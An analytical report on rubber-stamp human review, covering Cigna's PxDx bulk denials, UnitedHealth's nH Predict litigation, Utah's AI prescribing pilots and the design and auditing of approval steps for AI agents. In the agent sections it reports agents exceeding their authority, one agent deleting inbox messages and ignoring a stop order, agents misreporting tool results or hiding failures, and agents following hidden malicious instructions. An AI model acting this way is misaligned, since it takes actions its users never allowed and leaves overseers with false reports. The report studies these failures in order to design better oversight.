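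Public software projects show a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI research projects typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

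Yet the company's share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not rise as human review declined. Much of the lost review may have been a formality, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The study can't separate these explanations because the company introduced AI authors and AI reviewers over the same period.

Reverts are also a crude measure of quality. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and that may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Some faults, such as a security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain, can stay hidden for years. He and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their former level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, which could even mean that quality fell. The developers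 may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or fixing new ones that the AI had introduced, and the researchers could not tell which without the company's bug reports.

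## Insurance denials signed in bulk and AI prescribing under review

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed denials without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna disputes that description. In Utah, which is trying out AI that issues prescriptions, doctors check every decision at first and fewer as the system builds up a record.

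### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In many US states, an insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds only after a company doctor has reviewed it. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy, then use medical judgement. Processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without question.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, made denials much cheaper. The company listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and queued those that didn't match for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

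Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, they would have needed 50,000 hours, which is nearly 150 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

The doctors saw no patient records, according to former employees, so more time alone would not have been enough for them to catch a wrong denial. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender. If this account is right, the sign-offs were nominal, because a doctor had no way to notice a mistake. Cigna also gave its medical directors a reason to hurry by sending them a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

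The denials may often have been right. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said it identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse. ProPublica's investigation gives no error rate but describes one denial that an independent reviewer overturned. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a test was the obvious way to find one. An outside doctor then read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records too, so having the file didn't guarantee a sensible review.

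Appeals could correct few of these mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If wrongly denied patients appealed at that rate, even a flawless appeals process would correct only one wrong denial in 20. The small sums involved help explain why so few people appeal. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. ProPublica reported that in May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, wrote to Cigna that patients might be paying for care their insurance should cover.

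Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. That may be true, since the same software could approve the claims that match and queue the rest for denial, but ProPublica could not establish how many claims it approved. Cigna also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that PxDx is simple code matching and not AI. The code-matching claim fits ProPublica's description of a fixed list, but it makes little difference to the sign-off, because a doctor who approves output without reading it provides no check on either kind of system.

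### The lawsuits against Cigna

Cigna members sued the company in California federal court in July 2023. They argued that it had not given insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them.

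The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Patients may not know whether a medical director studied their file or clicked through a batch, because the signed letter looks much the same either way.

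By August 2026 the California court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that they should represent a class of patients, and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, is using the same witnesses.

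### UnitedHealth's care-prediction tool

In the case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, the company says its doctors do read the file. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on the records of similar patients. The plaintiffs, who had Medicare Advantage plans (Medicare benefits provided by private insurers), allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage.

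UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physician medical directors. The director reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

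Even on this account, the tool has some influence, because coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still needs the facility. The prediction therefore helps determine when a case reaches a physician, even if the physician then judges it independently. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If so, the influence was more direct, because even staff with plenty of time and the full record would have had a reason to agree with the software.

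Two figures often quoted against UnitedHealth are weaker evidence than they seem. A Senate investigation found that its denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth, a subsidiary, brought its own staff and procedures along with the tool, so the tool may not be the only cause. A higher denial rate also doesn't show which denials were wrong. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) responds to social media posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". That figure comes from the complaint and refers to denials that patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

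The judge dismissed most of the original claims, holding that federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The contract claims survive. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must determine whether they did. As with the EU and UK tests for automated decisions, the answer may depend largely on how closely a doctor can follow a prediction before the decision stops being the doctor's own.

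The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. These records could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the tool, which their signatures alone would not show. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code or data.

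The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence based on the premiums it had filed with regulators.

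### State laws on who may deny a claim

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits almost exactly what ProPublica described. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law covers reviews done after treatment, and it applies to any algorithm or "other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by showing that its system isn't AI.

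Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, forbids using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial. That wording, like "solely" in the GDPR, could allow a nominal reviewer.

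These laws specify what the doctor must consider but not how long to spend on each claim or how many claims one doctor may handle. They also leave many patients out. State insurance law generally doesn't govern plans that large employers fund themselves, and the UnitedHealth ruling shows how federal law can displace state-law claims about Medicare Advantage.

California's law opens the software to inspection by regulators, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit how reviewers use automated systems. Inspecting the software would show what it recommends, but to test whether doctors comply, a regulator would also need to know which records they opened and for how long, and have someone reread a sample of the denied claims. In 2023, the Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" PxDx's output would find it difficult to comply with state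 law, but it was giving an opinion on a reporter's description and had no such evidence.

### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can have the state temporarily waive particular rules for a company while it monitors the results. Its first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system also checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and refers doubtful cases to a physician.

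The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three stages of review. A newer pilot follows the same pattern. It allows Nolla Health's AI to write new prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Utah added it and two other health pilots in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

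| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each one before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |
| Medicines | 192 listed | A short list of topical treatments |

The acne pilot loosens review sooner, even though no earlier prescriber has chosen the medicine. The low risk of most creams and gels may justify that, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. Doctronic's first stage ends after 250 patients, so many of the 192 medicines on its list might not come up before then. The signed agreement sets that threshold, although *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives it as 250 renewals for each class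 of drug. That would be a much stronger test, with 2,250 renewals across the list's nine classes.

Doctronic's best-known result predates the pilot. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure appears to come from a study, co-authored by Doctronic's chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system and the physicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases and on the leading diagnosis in 81%. Planning treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

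In April 2026 the renewals pilot was still in its first stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department planned to share figures on how often the AI and physicians agreed. High agreement would be as hard to interpret as a low change rate. The state's further analysis of disagreements can't find errors that both the AI and the physician missed.

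### Whether 100 clean cases are enough

If a physician approves all of the first 100 acne prescriptions unchanged, the AI's error rate could still be as high as 3%, even if the physician never misses an error. At that rate, about one in 20 runs of 100 prescriptions would contain no errors. If the physician catches only a third of errors, as doctors did in the experiment with AI-drafted messages, the error rate could be as high as about 9%.

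Rare errors are even harder to rule out. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 has a 10% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. For the renewals pilot, that chance is 22% by the end of the first stage and 71% by the end of the second.

The first loosening may still be reasonable, because a physician continues to review every decision, though only after the patient gets the medicine. A review within a day or two usually leaves time to stop a cream that someone will use for weeks, but the same delay could be dangerous with a blood thinner.

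The move to sampling is a much bigger step. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Sampling can reveal that errors have become common, but it can't protect most individual patients. Pharmacists still know which renewals come from the AI, and both they and patients can refer those renewals to a physician.

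A clean record also applies only to the version of the AI that produced it. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and to use clinical outcomes in training. Once the stage in which a physician reviews every case is over, an update might correct one mistake but introduce another. The proposal does not say that an update sends the system back to an earlier stage.

### Who decides when to loosen review

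The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't approve a pilot by itself. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also join the agreement. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's licensing division. Doctronic's proposal defines each stage by a number of patients and lists benchmarks, including agreement between the AI and physicians, without giving a pass mark. The state's April letter also requires the company to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second stage, but doesn't define the term.

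The state would base that decision on monthly data supplied by Doctronic. The agreement refers to the company's in-house physicians. If they do the reviewing, their employer has an interest in how many errors they report. The state can cancel the pilot at any time. Before the launch, it consulted practising doctors and adopted many of the safeguards they suggested.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. It pointed out that the board's role is advisory and objected that the members had acted outside a public meeting. Its main argument was that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. That argument holds only if the physicians would notice a bad renewal, and the letter contains no evidence on that point.

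The agreement explicitly allows one kind of nominal sign-off. Utah will not discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber on an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. The name presumably lets the prescription pass through a system that expects one. A physician who reviews renewals in the first stage is more than a named prescriber, so the waiver should not apply. Patients who are harmed can still sue the company.

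### How far single cases can take us

If Cigna's internal records are accurate, a large insurer could reduce a legally required medical review to 1.2 seconds of clicking. One such case would show that this failure is possible, but not how common it is. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed across the industry, and Muney said his team had built one at UnitedHealthcare, which did not directly say whether it uses one. Reporters and lawyers look for cases where something seems to have gone wrong, so insurers whose doctors read the files are less likely to get public attention.

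The Utah pilots likewise show that a state and a company can agree on staged review, but not that staged review keeps patients safe. Showing that would require comparing it with ordinary renewals, where the standard may be low. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks about side effects every time could do better, even if the physician reviewing it catches very little.

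## Designing an approval step for an AI agent

Utah's stages resemble the way a hospital gives a resident more freedom. The way hospitals supervise residents is a useful model for an approval step, but agents differ from residents in ways that change the design.

### What carries over from residents

An AI agent has nothing at stake comparable to the licence a medical resident can lose, so any accountability in the approval step has to come from the people around the agent.

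Residents also learn from correction, so an attending who explains a mistake can hope not to see it again, which saves some review time later. An agent usually retains a correction only if someone adds it to the agent's instructions or the developer trains the model on it. The fix can then reach every copy of the agent at once. But the developer can also replace the model overnight, and what reviewers had learned about the old model's weaknesses may no longer apply.

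Attendings were once residents and made many of the same mistakes, so they know where to look. Agents' errors can be less familiar. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents calling nonexistent tools or misreporting what a real tool returned. Agents may also resemble one another more than residents do, since copies of one agent share the same weaknesses. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, which found security flaws in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same errors from every model.

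An agent works faster than anyone can read, but many of its actions can wait in a queue overnight with no downside except the delay. A resident with a bleeding patient, by contrast, can't wait for the attending to wake up.

The principle of matching supervision to the case carries over best to AI agents. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, advises supervisors to consider the resident's experience, the complexity of the problem and the consequences of an error, and to reassess the resident's autonomy routinely. Experience is the hardest of these to judge in an agent. Relins and Birks argue that findings about a general-purpose model in one setting transfer poorly to another, because the model's tasks have no settled standard of success. An agent's good record with refunds may be weak evidence of how it will handle complaints.

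### When a resident has to call

An attending surgeon can't review a decision they never hear about. For *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009), researchers asked residents at four teaching hospitals about critical events among their patients. The attending had not been told about 26 of the 80 events. The residents thought safe care didn't require contacting the attending in 61 of the 80, yet talking to the attending changed the patient's management in 18 of the 54 events they did discuss. The residents said the attendings were always receptive, so fear of an angry response doesn't explain why some events went unreported.

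Chiefs of surgery at four Boston hospitals wrote a card listing the triggers that require a resident to call the attending. The main message of CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm* is "if you have to check the card, call the attending." For some triggers, such as a critical change in the patient's condition, the resident must notify the attending, generally within an hour. Others, such as discharging a patient, require discussion and approval (CRICO, 2021).

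Arriaga, Elbardissi and Regenbogen (2011), in *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns*, studied hospitals that made such guidelines their policy. The share of critical events that attendings never heard about fell from 33% to 2% (one of 47), according to the medical news site MDedge. Other changes may have helped, since this was a before-and-after comparison, but the fall is too large to be chance. The result is good evidence that explicit triggers produce more calls, but not that patients did better.

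A designer could translate the surgical triggers for an agent roughly as follows.

| The resident calls when | The software stops the agent when |
|---|---|
| The team wants to discharge a patient or move one out of intensive care | The next action would be hard to reverse, such as a payment |
| A patient's condition changes critically | Spending, error rates or test results leave their normal range |
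| The case feels more complicated than the resident can manage | The agent reports uncertainty or keeps failing at the same step |
| A nurse, another doctor or the patient asks for the attending | A screening model, a colleague or a customer objects |

The third trigger depends on the agent's own judgement. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes training its models to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions. The training may have had some effect, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that is confident and wrong won't pause, just as the residents didn't call when they saw no need.

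The other triggers therefore have to work whether or not the agent identifies a need for approval, and instructing the agent is not enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a separate layer of software between the agent and its tools that enforces the agent's permissions and writes the audit record. Hospitals have no equivalent, because a resident still has to decide to call.

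### Which actions need a person

An action needs a person's approval if nobody can reverse it, if a mistake would do serious harm, or if it goes beyond the agent's task. It is harder than it seems to tell whether an action meets any of these conditions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a full reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state completely, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post fails the third condition because people may already have read it. Even restoring a file from a backup can erase what a colleague has added since the backup was made.

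Their study also shows that reversibility labels can be unreliable. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. One of the two researchers then reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help and agreed with only 75. He rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to reverse than first rated. The labels that come with the tools aren't a safe substitute, because they implied a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that the researchers could compare. A cautious design therefore treats an unknown action as irreversible until someone has tested that it can be undone.

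A rough calculation can help show which actions are worth reviewing. Suppose a review takes six minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, 1% of the actions are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Stopping one error then takes 200 reviews and costs $1,200. Review is worthwhile if the average error would cost more than that, as with a deleted customer database but not a clumsy draft.

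How often agents go beyond the task depends on the model. When OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The newer model still isn't safe to leave alone. According to OpenAI, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it still received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

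Ghanem adds criteria, including whether a machine can verify the result and how quickly the action must happen. If a program can check an answer conclusively, a person's review adds little. If an attack on a network will succeed within seconds, a person can only set the limits of the response beforehand.

Sorting actions this way has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a US government consultation, said only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. But the case for sorting rests on reasoning and on small tests with files and databases. Nobody seems to have compared the harm done with and without such a rule.

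### Approving the plan

For a task with dozens of steps, a person can approve the plan instead of each action. Anthropic argues that people most want to judge the overall strategy, and its users reject far more plans than single commands. However, nobody has tested how many bad plans they catch.

A person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. For example, "email the invoice to the client" is a sound step, but the agent may later pick the wrong client. An approved plan is probably most useful as a definition of what the task includes. Software can compare each action with the plan and return any departure to the person.

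### Automated screening first

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three stages. Fixed rules first block forbidden actions, other rules then allow low-risk ones, and only the remaining actions go to a person. In many products, a second AI model also screens these remaining actions.

This choice has the best evidence of any in the sequence. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic gate, which tracks where each file's contents came from. In runs with a hidden malicious instruction, one agent did something forbidden in 52 of 120 runs without the gate and 6 of 120 with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents ran on small, older models and the attacks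 were scripted, so the exact figures may not carry over.

The gate depends on complete records. When some events were missing from the log, its detection rate for multi-step violations fell from 86% to 64%. Hossain and colleagues had the gate return "unknown" in such cases, and suggest sending these to a person with the missing evidence marked. Screening by AI can also be inconsistent. Developers of the coding tool Cursor ran the same test cases through its classifier repeatedly. If it allowed a case six times and blocked it four, they took that as a sign that their policy was unclear.

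Screening saves the reviewer's time but does not necessarily make the reviewer better at catching bad actions. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions a model passed on to them blocked no more of the bad ones. Attackers may also target the reviewer. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A sudden burst of approval requests should therefore itself be a trigger.

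### Records from logs and sources

The reviewer should see what the agent did, not only the agent's description of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, one participant had an agent order food online and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

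An agent's report can also conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs and finishes the task without mentioning this. A reviewer who relies on the agent's report would have no reason to ask about the file, but a log kept by other software would show the failed attempt to open it.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction word for word, shows the exact action, describes the combined effect of the steps so far, and links each claim to the recorded event that supports it. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests with this screen than with any of the other three versions in the experiment. The experiment was small, but it is reasonably good evidence for showing reviewers more of the record. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did no better with this screen than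 with a plain log, approving seven of 30 such requests with either.

A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

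### Judging before reading the recommendation

An independent check is a sensible precaution, but the argument for it is mainly theoretical, and experiments with doctors have only partly supported it.

A fully independent check would mean redoing the agent's work, which is rarely practical. A less demanding version might work for decisions with a simple answer. Suppose an agent proposes a refund of $400. The reviewer first sees the customer's complaint and order history, enters an amount, and only then sees the agent's figure. If the two differ widely, the reviewer has to look again. For a software command, the reviewer could list the files the task should touch before seeing the command. Nobody appears to have tested either method on agents, so it would be wise to try both on a few high-stakes decisions before requiring them everywhere.

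### A minimum time and a maximum caseload

There is moderately good evidence that overloaded reviewers miss more, including the small experiment on reading speed and the large study of anaesthesiologists. Neither study gives a number that an organisation could use for agents.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses, which works only if someone has identified those weaknesses.

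The minimum time for a review should determine how many reviewers an organisation needs. If a proper review takes six minutes and a person can review attentively for four hours a day, each person can make at most 40 decisions a day. The four hours are an assumption that the organisation would have to test. When the queue exceeds the reviewers' combined limit, the agents wait. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. A countdown that greys out the "approve" button is a poor way to enforce the minimum, because a reviewer can wait it out while reading something else, and forcing people to answer more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

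### Power to refuse and a named owner

A reviewer needs to be able to refuse or change an action, pause the agent and withdraw its access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". An unanswered request should count as a refusal, or the agent will go ahead whenever the reviewer is too busy to answer.

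The authority to refuse is not enough if reviewers are penalized for using it. Cigna's scorecards rewarded its doctors for speed, and a company that counts refusals against its reviewers would likewise discourage them from refusing. Refusing should take no more clicks or explanation than approving, and the reviewer's manager should not have a target that depends on the agent's output. No experiment with agents has isolated the effect of such penalties, so this advice rests on cases and research on accountability.

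One named person should answer for each agent at any given time, because people who share an inbox of approvals may each assume that someone else has looked. MDedge cites a 2007 analysis in which unclear responsibility played a part in 58% of communication breakdowns in surgery, and handovers in 43%. These figures cover only breakdowns, so they can't show how much a named owner would help. The owner must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong action, and needs a deputy who formally takes over when they leave.

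### Staged release with a way back

Organisations can review every action at first and loosen review as evidence accumulates, as Utah is doing with prescriptions. Without a formal scheme, users loosen review on their own. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, although experienced users may have been giving the agent harder tasks.

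A formal scheme should loosen review for one type of action at a time. It takes about 300 reviewed cases without an error to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be reasonably sure that it is below 0.1%, even if the reviewers miss nothing. At 20 reviews a day, 300 cases take three working weeks and 3,000 take 30 weeks.

Rules for restoring full review matter as much as rules for relaxing it. A new model version, a new tool or a serious error should automatically return the affected actions to full review, so that nobody has to argue for it under deadline pressure. Nobody has yet compared staged release of agents with any alternative.

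### An agent that takes 400 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and reviewing each one properly takes six minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five people. If 5% of the actions are irreversible, reviewing only those 20 would take two hours.

That result depends heavily on the definition of "irreversible". Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface appear irreversible, though its own model did the classifying. At that rate, the reviewer would have three actions to check, which would take about 20 minutes. Waghmare and Sufi applied a stricter rule to recorded sessions that contained no attack. The rule stopped nearly every action that was neither read-only nor fully restorable, or 1,904 of 8,761 actions (22%). At that rate, the reviewer would have 87 actions to check, which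 would take almost nine hours.

If a person reviews 5% of the day's actions, the other 380 rely on automated screening, limits on what the agent can reach, and backups. If 1% of those 380 are wrong, there are about four errors a day. If screening stops 89% of the errors, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands, about two still get through in a five-day week. The real number is probably higher, because ordinary mistakes are harder to spot than dangerous commands.

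Those errors are recoverable only if somebody finds them in time. A backup kept for 30 days cannot undo a mistake found after 60. The organisation also needs automatic tests, a way for customers and colleagues to report problems, and a person who regularly examines a sample of the unreviewed actions. It also has to watch for steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together, like those that sent raw invoice rows to the auditor.

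At the same error rate, one of the 20 reviewed actions is wrong each week. If screening removes 89% of those errors first, the reviewer sees a wrong action only about once every nine weeks. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so even with a small, well-chosen caseload, the reviewer could start approving actions without properly checking them unless the organisation deliberately adds known errors to the caseload.

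### Whether review cancels the savings

Checking an agent's work properly may take as much time as the agent saves. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one participant said they would rather do a task alone than check an agent's every step. But checking only at the end can be slower than checking along the way, because an early mistake may spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues built a model to schedule the agent's pauses for checks by comparing the time each check takes with the time needed to redo spoiled work. In an experiment with 48 people, those checkpoints cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end.

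The agents in that experiment made mistakes that the participants had to repair, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that seldom fails. The experiment also measured the saving against late review rather than no review. In the 400-action example, two hours of checking leaves a large saving if the work would have taken a person all week, and none if it would have taken two hours. Where a proper check takes as long as the work itself, the objection is correct. The organisation can then do the work itself or let the agent act only where mistakes are easy to undo, because a rushed sign-off would save time but would no longer be a real check.

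Others conclude instead that a human check this weak should be removed. They have a strong case for routine commands, because Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to its classifier. A nominal sign-off can also do harm if other people become less careful because they think someone is checking.

But the testers' catch rate can be improved, since reviewers did much better when they could see the record. The owner of a project also knows what they asked for, which the classifier often misjudged. For some decisions about people, the law imposes extra duties if no human is meaningfully involved. The better rule is to remove a human check only after measuring what it catches that the other safeguards miss, and to have a replacement running first if it catches anything that matters.

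## Auditing whether approvers check

An approval log records who clicked, when, and on which item. The entry is the same whether the reviewer read the whole file or none of it. Medicare's auditors had this problem with countersignatures, which didn't show whether the attending physician had done anything. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a recorded review may be little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harmful action. Approval rates don't help much either, since a careful and a careless reviewer can both approve 98.6% of outputs. An auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the approvals themselves.

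### Time and opened files

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because software can record when a reviewer opens a case and when they decide. It means little without a tested minimum, which an organisation can set by giving competent reviewers some cases with known faults and timing those who find the faults. Approvals much faster than any of these times probably involved no real check. The auditor should measure the share of approvals below the minimum rather than the average time, because one long case can hide many short ones. For example, a reviewer who approves 59 cases in five seconds each and leaves one more open for an hour averages 65 seconds per case.

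Timing approvals exposes reviews that were too short to be real, but a long review can be inattentive too, and a reviewer who knows the minimum can wait it out. Timing can also be unfair to reviewers who did their checking earlier. An attending physician who has already examined the patient and settled the plan may countersign the note in four seconds, so a fast approval is a reason to look at the case more closely.

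Software can also record whether the reviewer opened the scan, the script or the full log before approving, which exposes approvals based on a summary alone. But reviewers who know that the auditor checks this will open the file whether or not they read it. An auditor could make this harder to fake by asking reviewers, after a few randomly chosen approvals, a question they can answer only from the raw data, such as which account the agent charged.

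### The Resident Supervision Index

Researchers in the US veterans' health system tried to measure supervision more directly. In 2008, staff at a clinic in Loma Linda, California, interviewed residents at the end of their shifts about randomly chosen visits. They asked how many minutes the attending physician had spent hearing about the case, discussing it, and taking part in the care. The Resident Supervision Index converts these minutes into scores between 0 and 1. Kashner, Byrne and colleagues applied it to 140 visits in *Measuring Progressive Independence With the Resident Supervision Index*.

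In 68 of the 140 visits, the attending only heard the resident present the case, and neither discussed the care nor joined in it. A yes-or-no record would still have shown perfect compliance, because every visit involved some supervision. Such a record would also not have shown the effect of workload. When the clinic performed 100 more procedures a day per attending, residents were about as likely to receive some direct supervision of their care, but that supervision was only a third as intense.

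The index is fairly reliable. *Measuring the intensity of resident supervision in the department of veterans affairs* (Byrne, Kashner and colleagues, 2010) reports that repeat interviews produced nearly the same answers, with agreement of 0.93 for residents and 0.88 for attendings on a scale where 1 is perfect. Residents and attendings agreed less with each other about the time spent (0.69), and the scores for the 140 visits used only the residents' answers.

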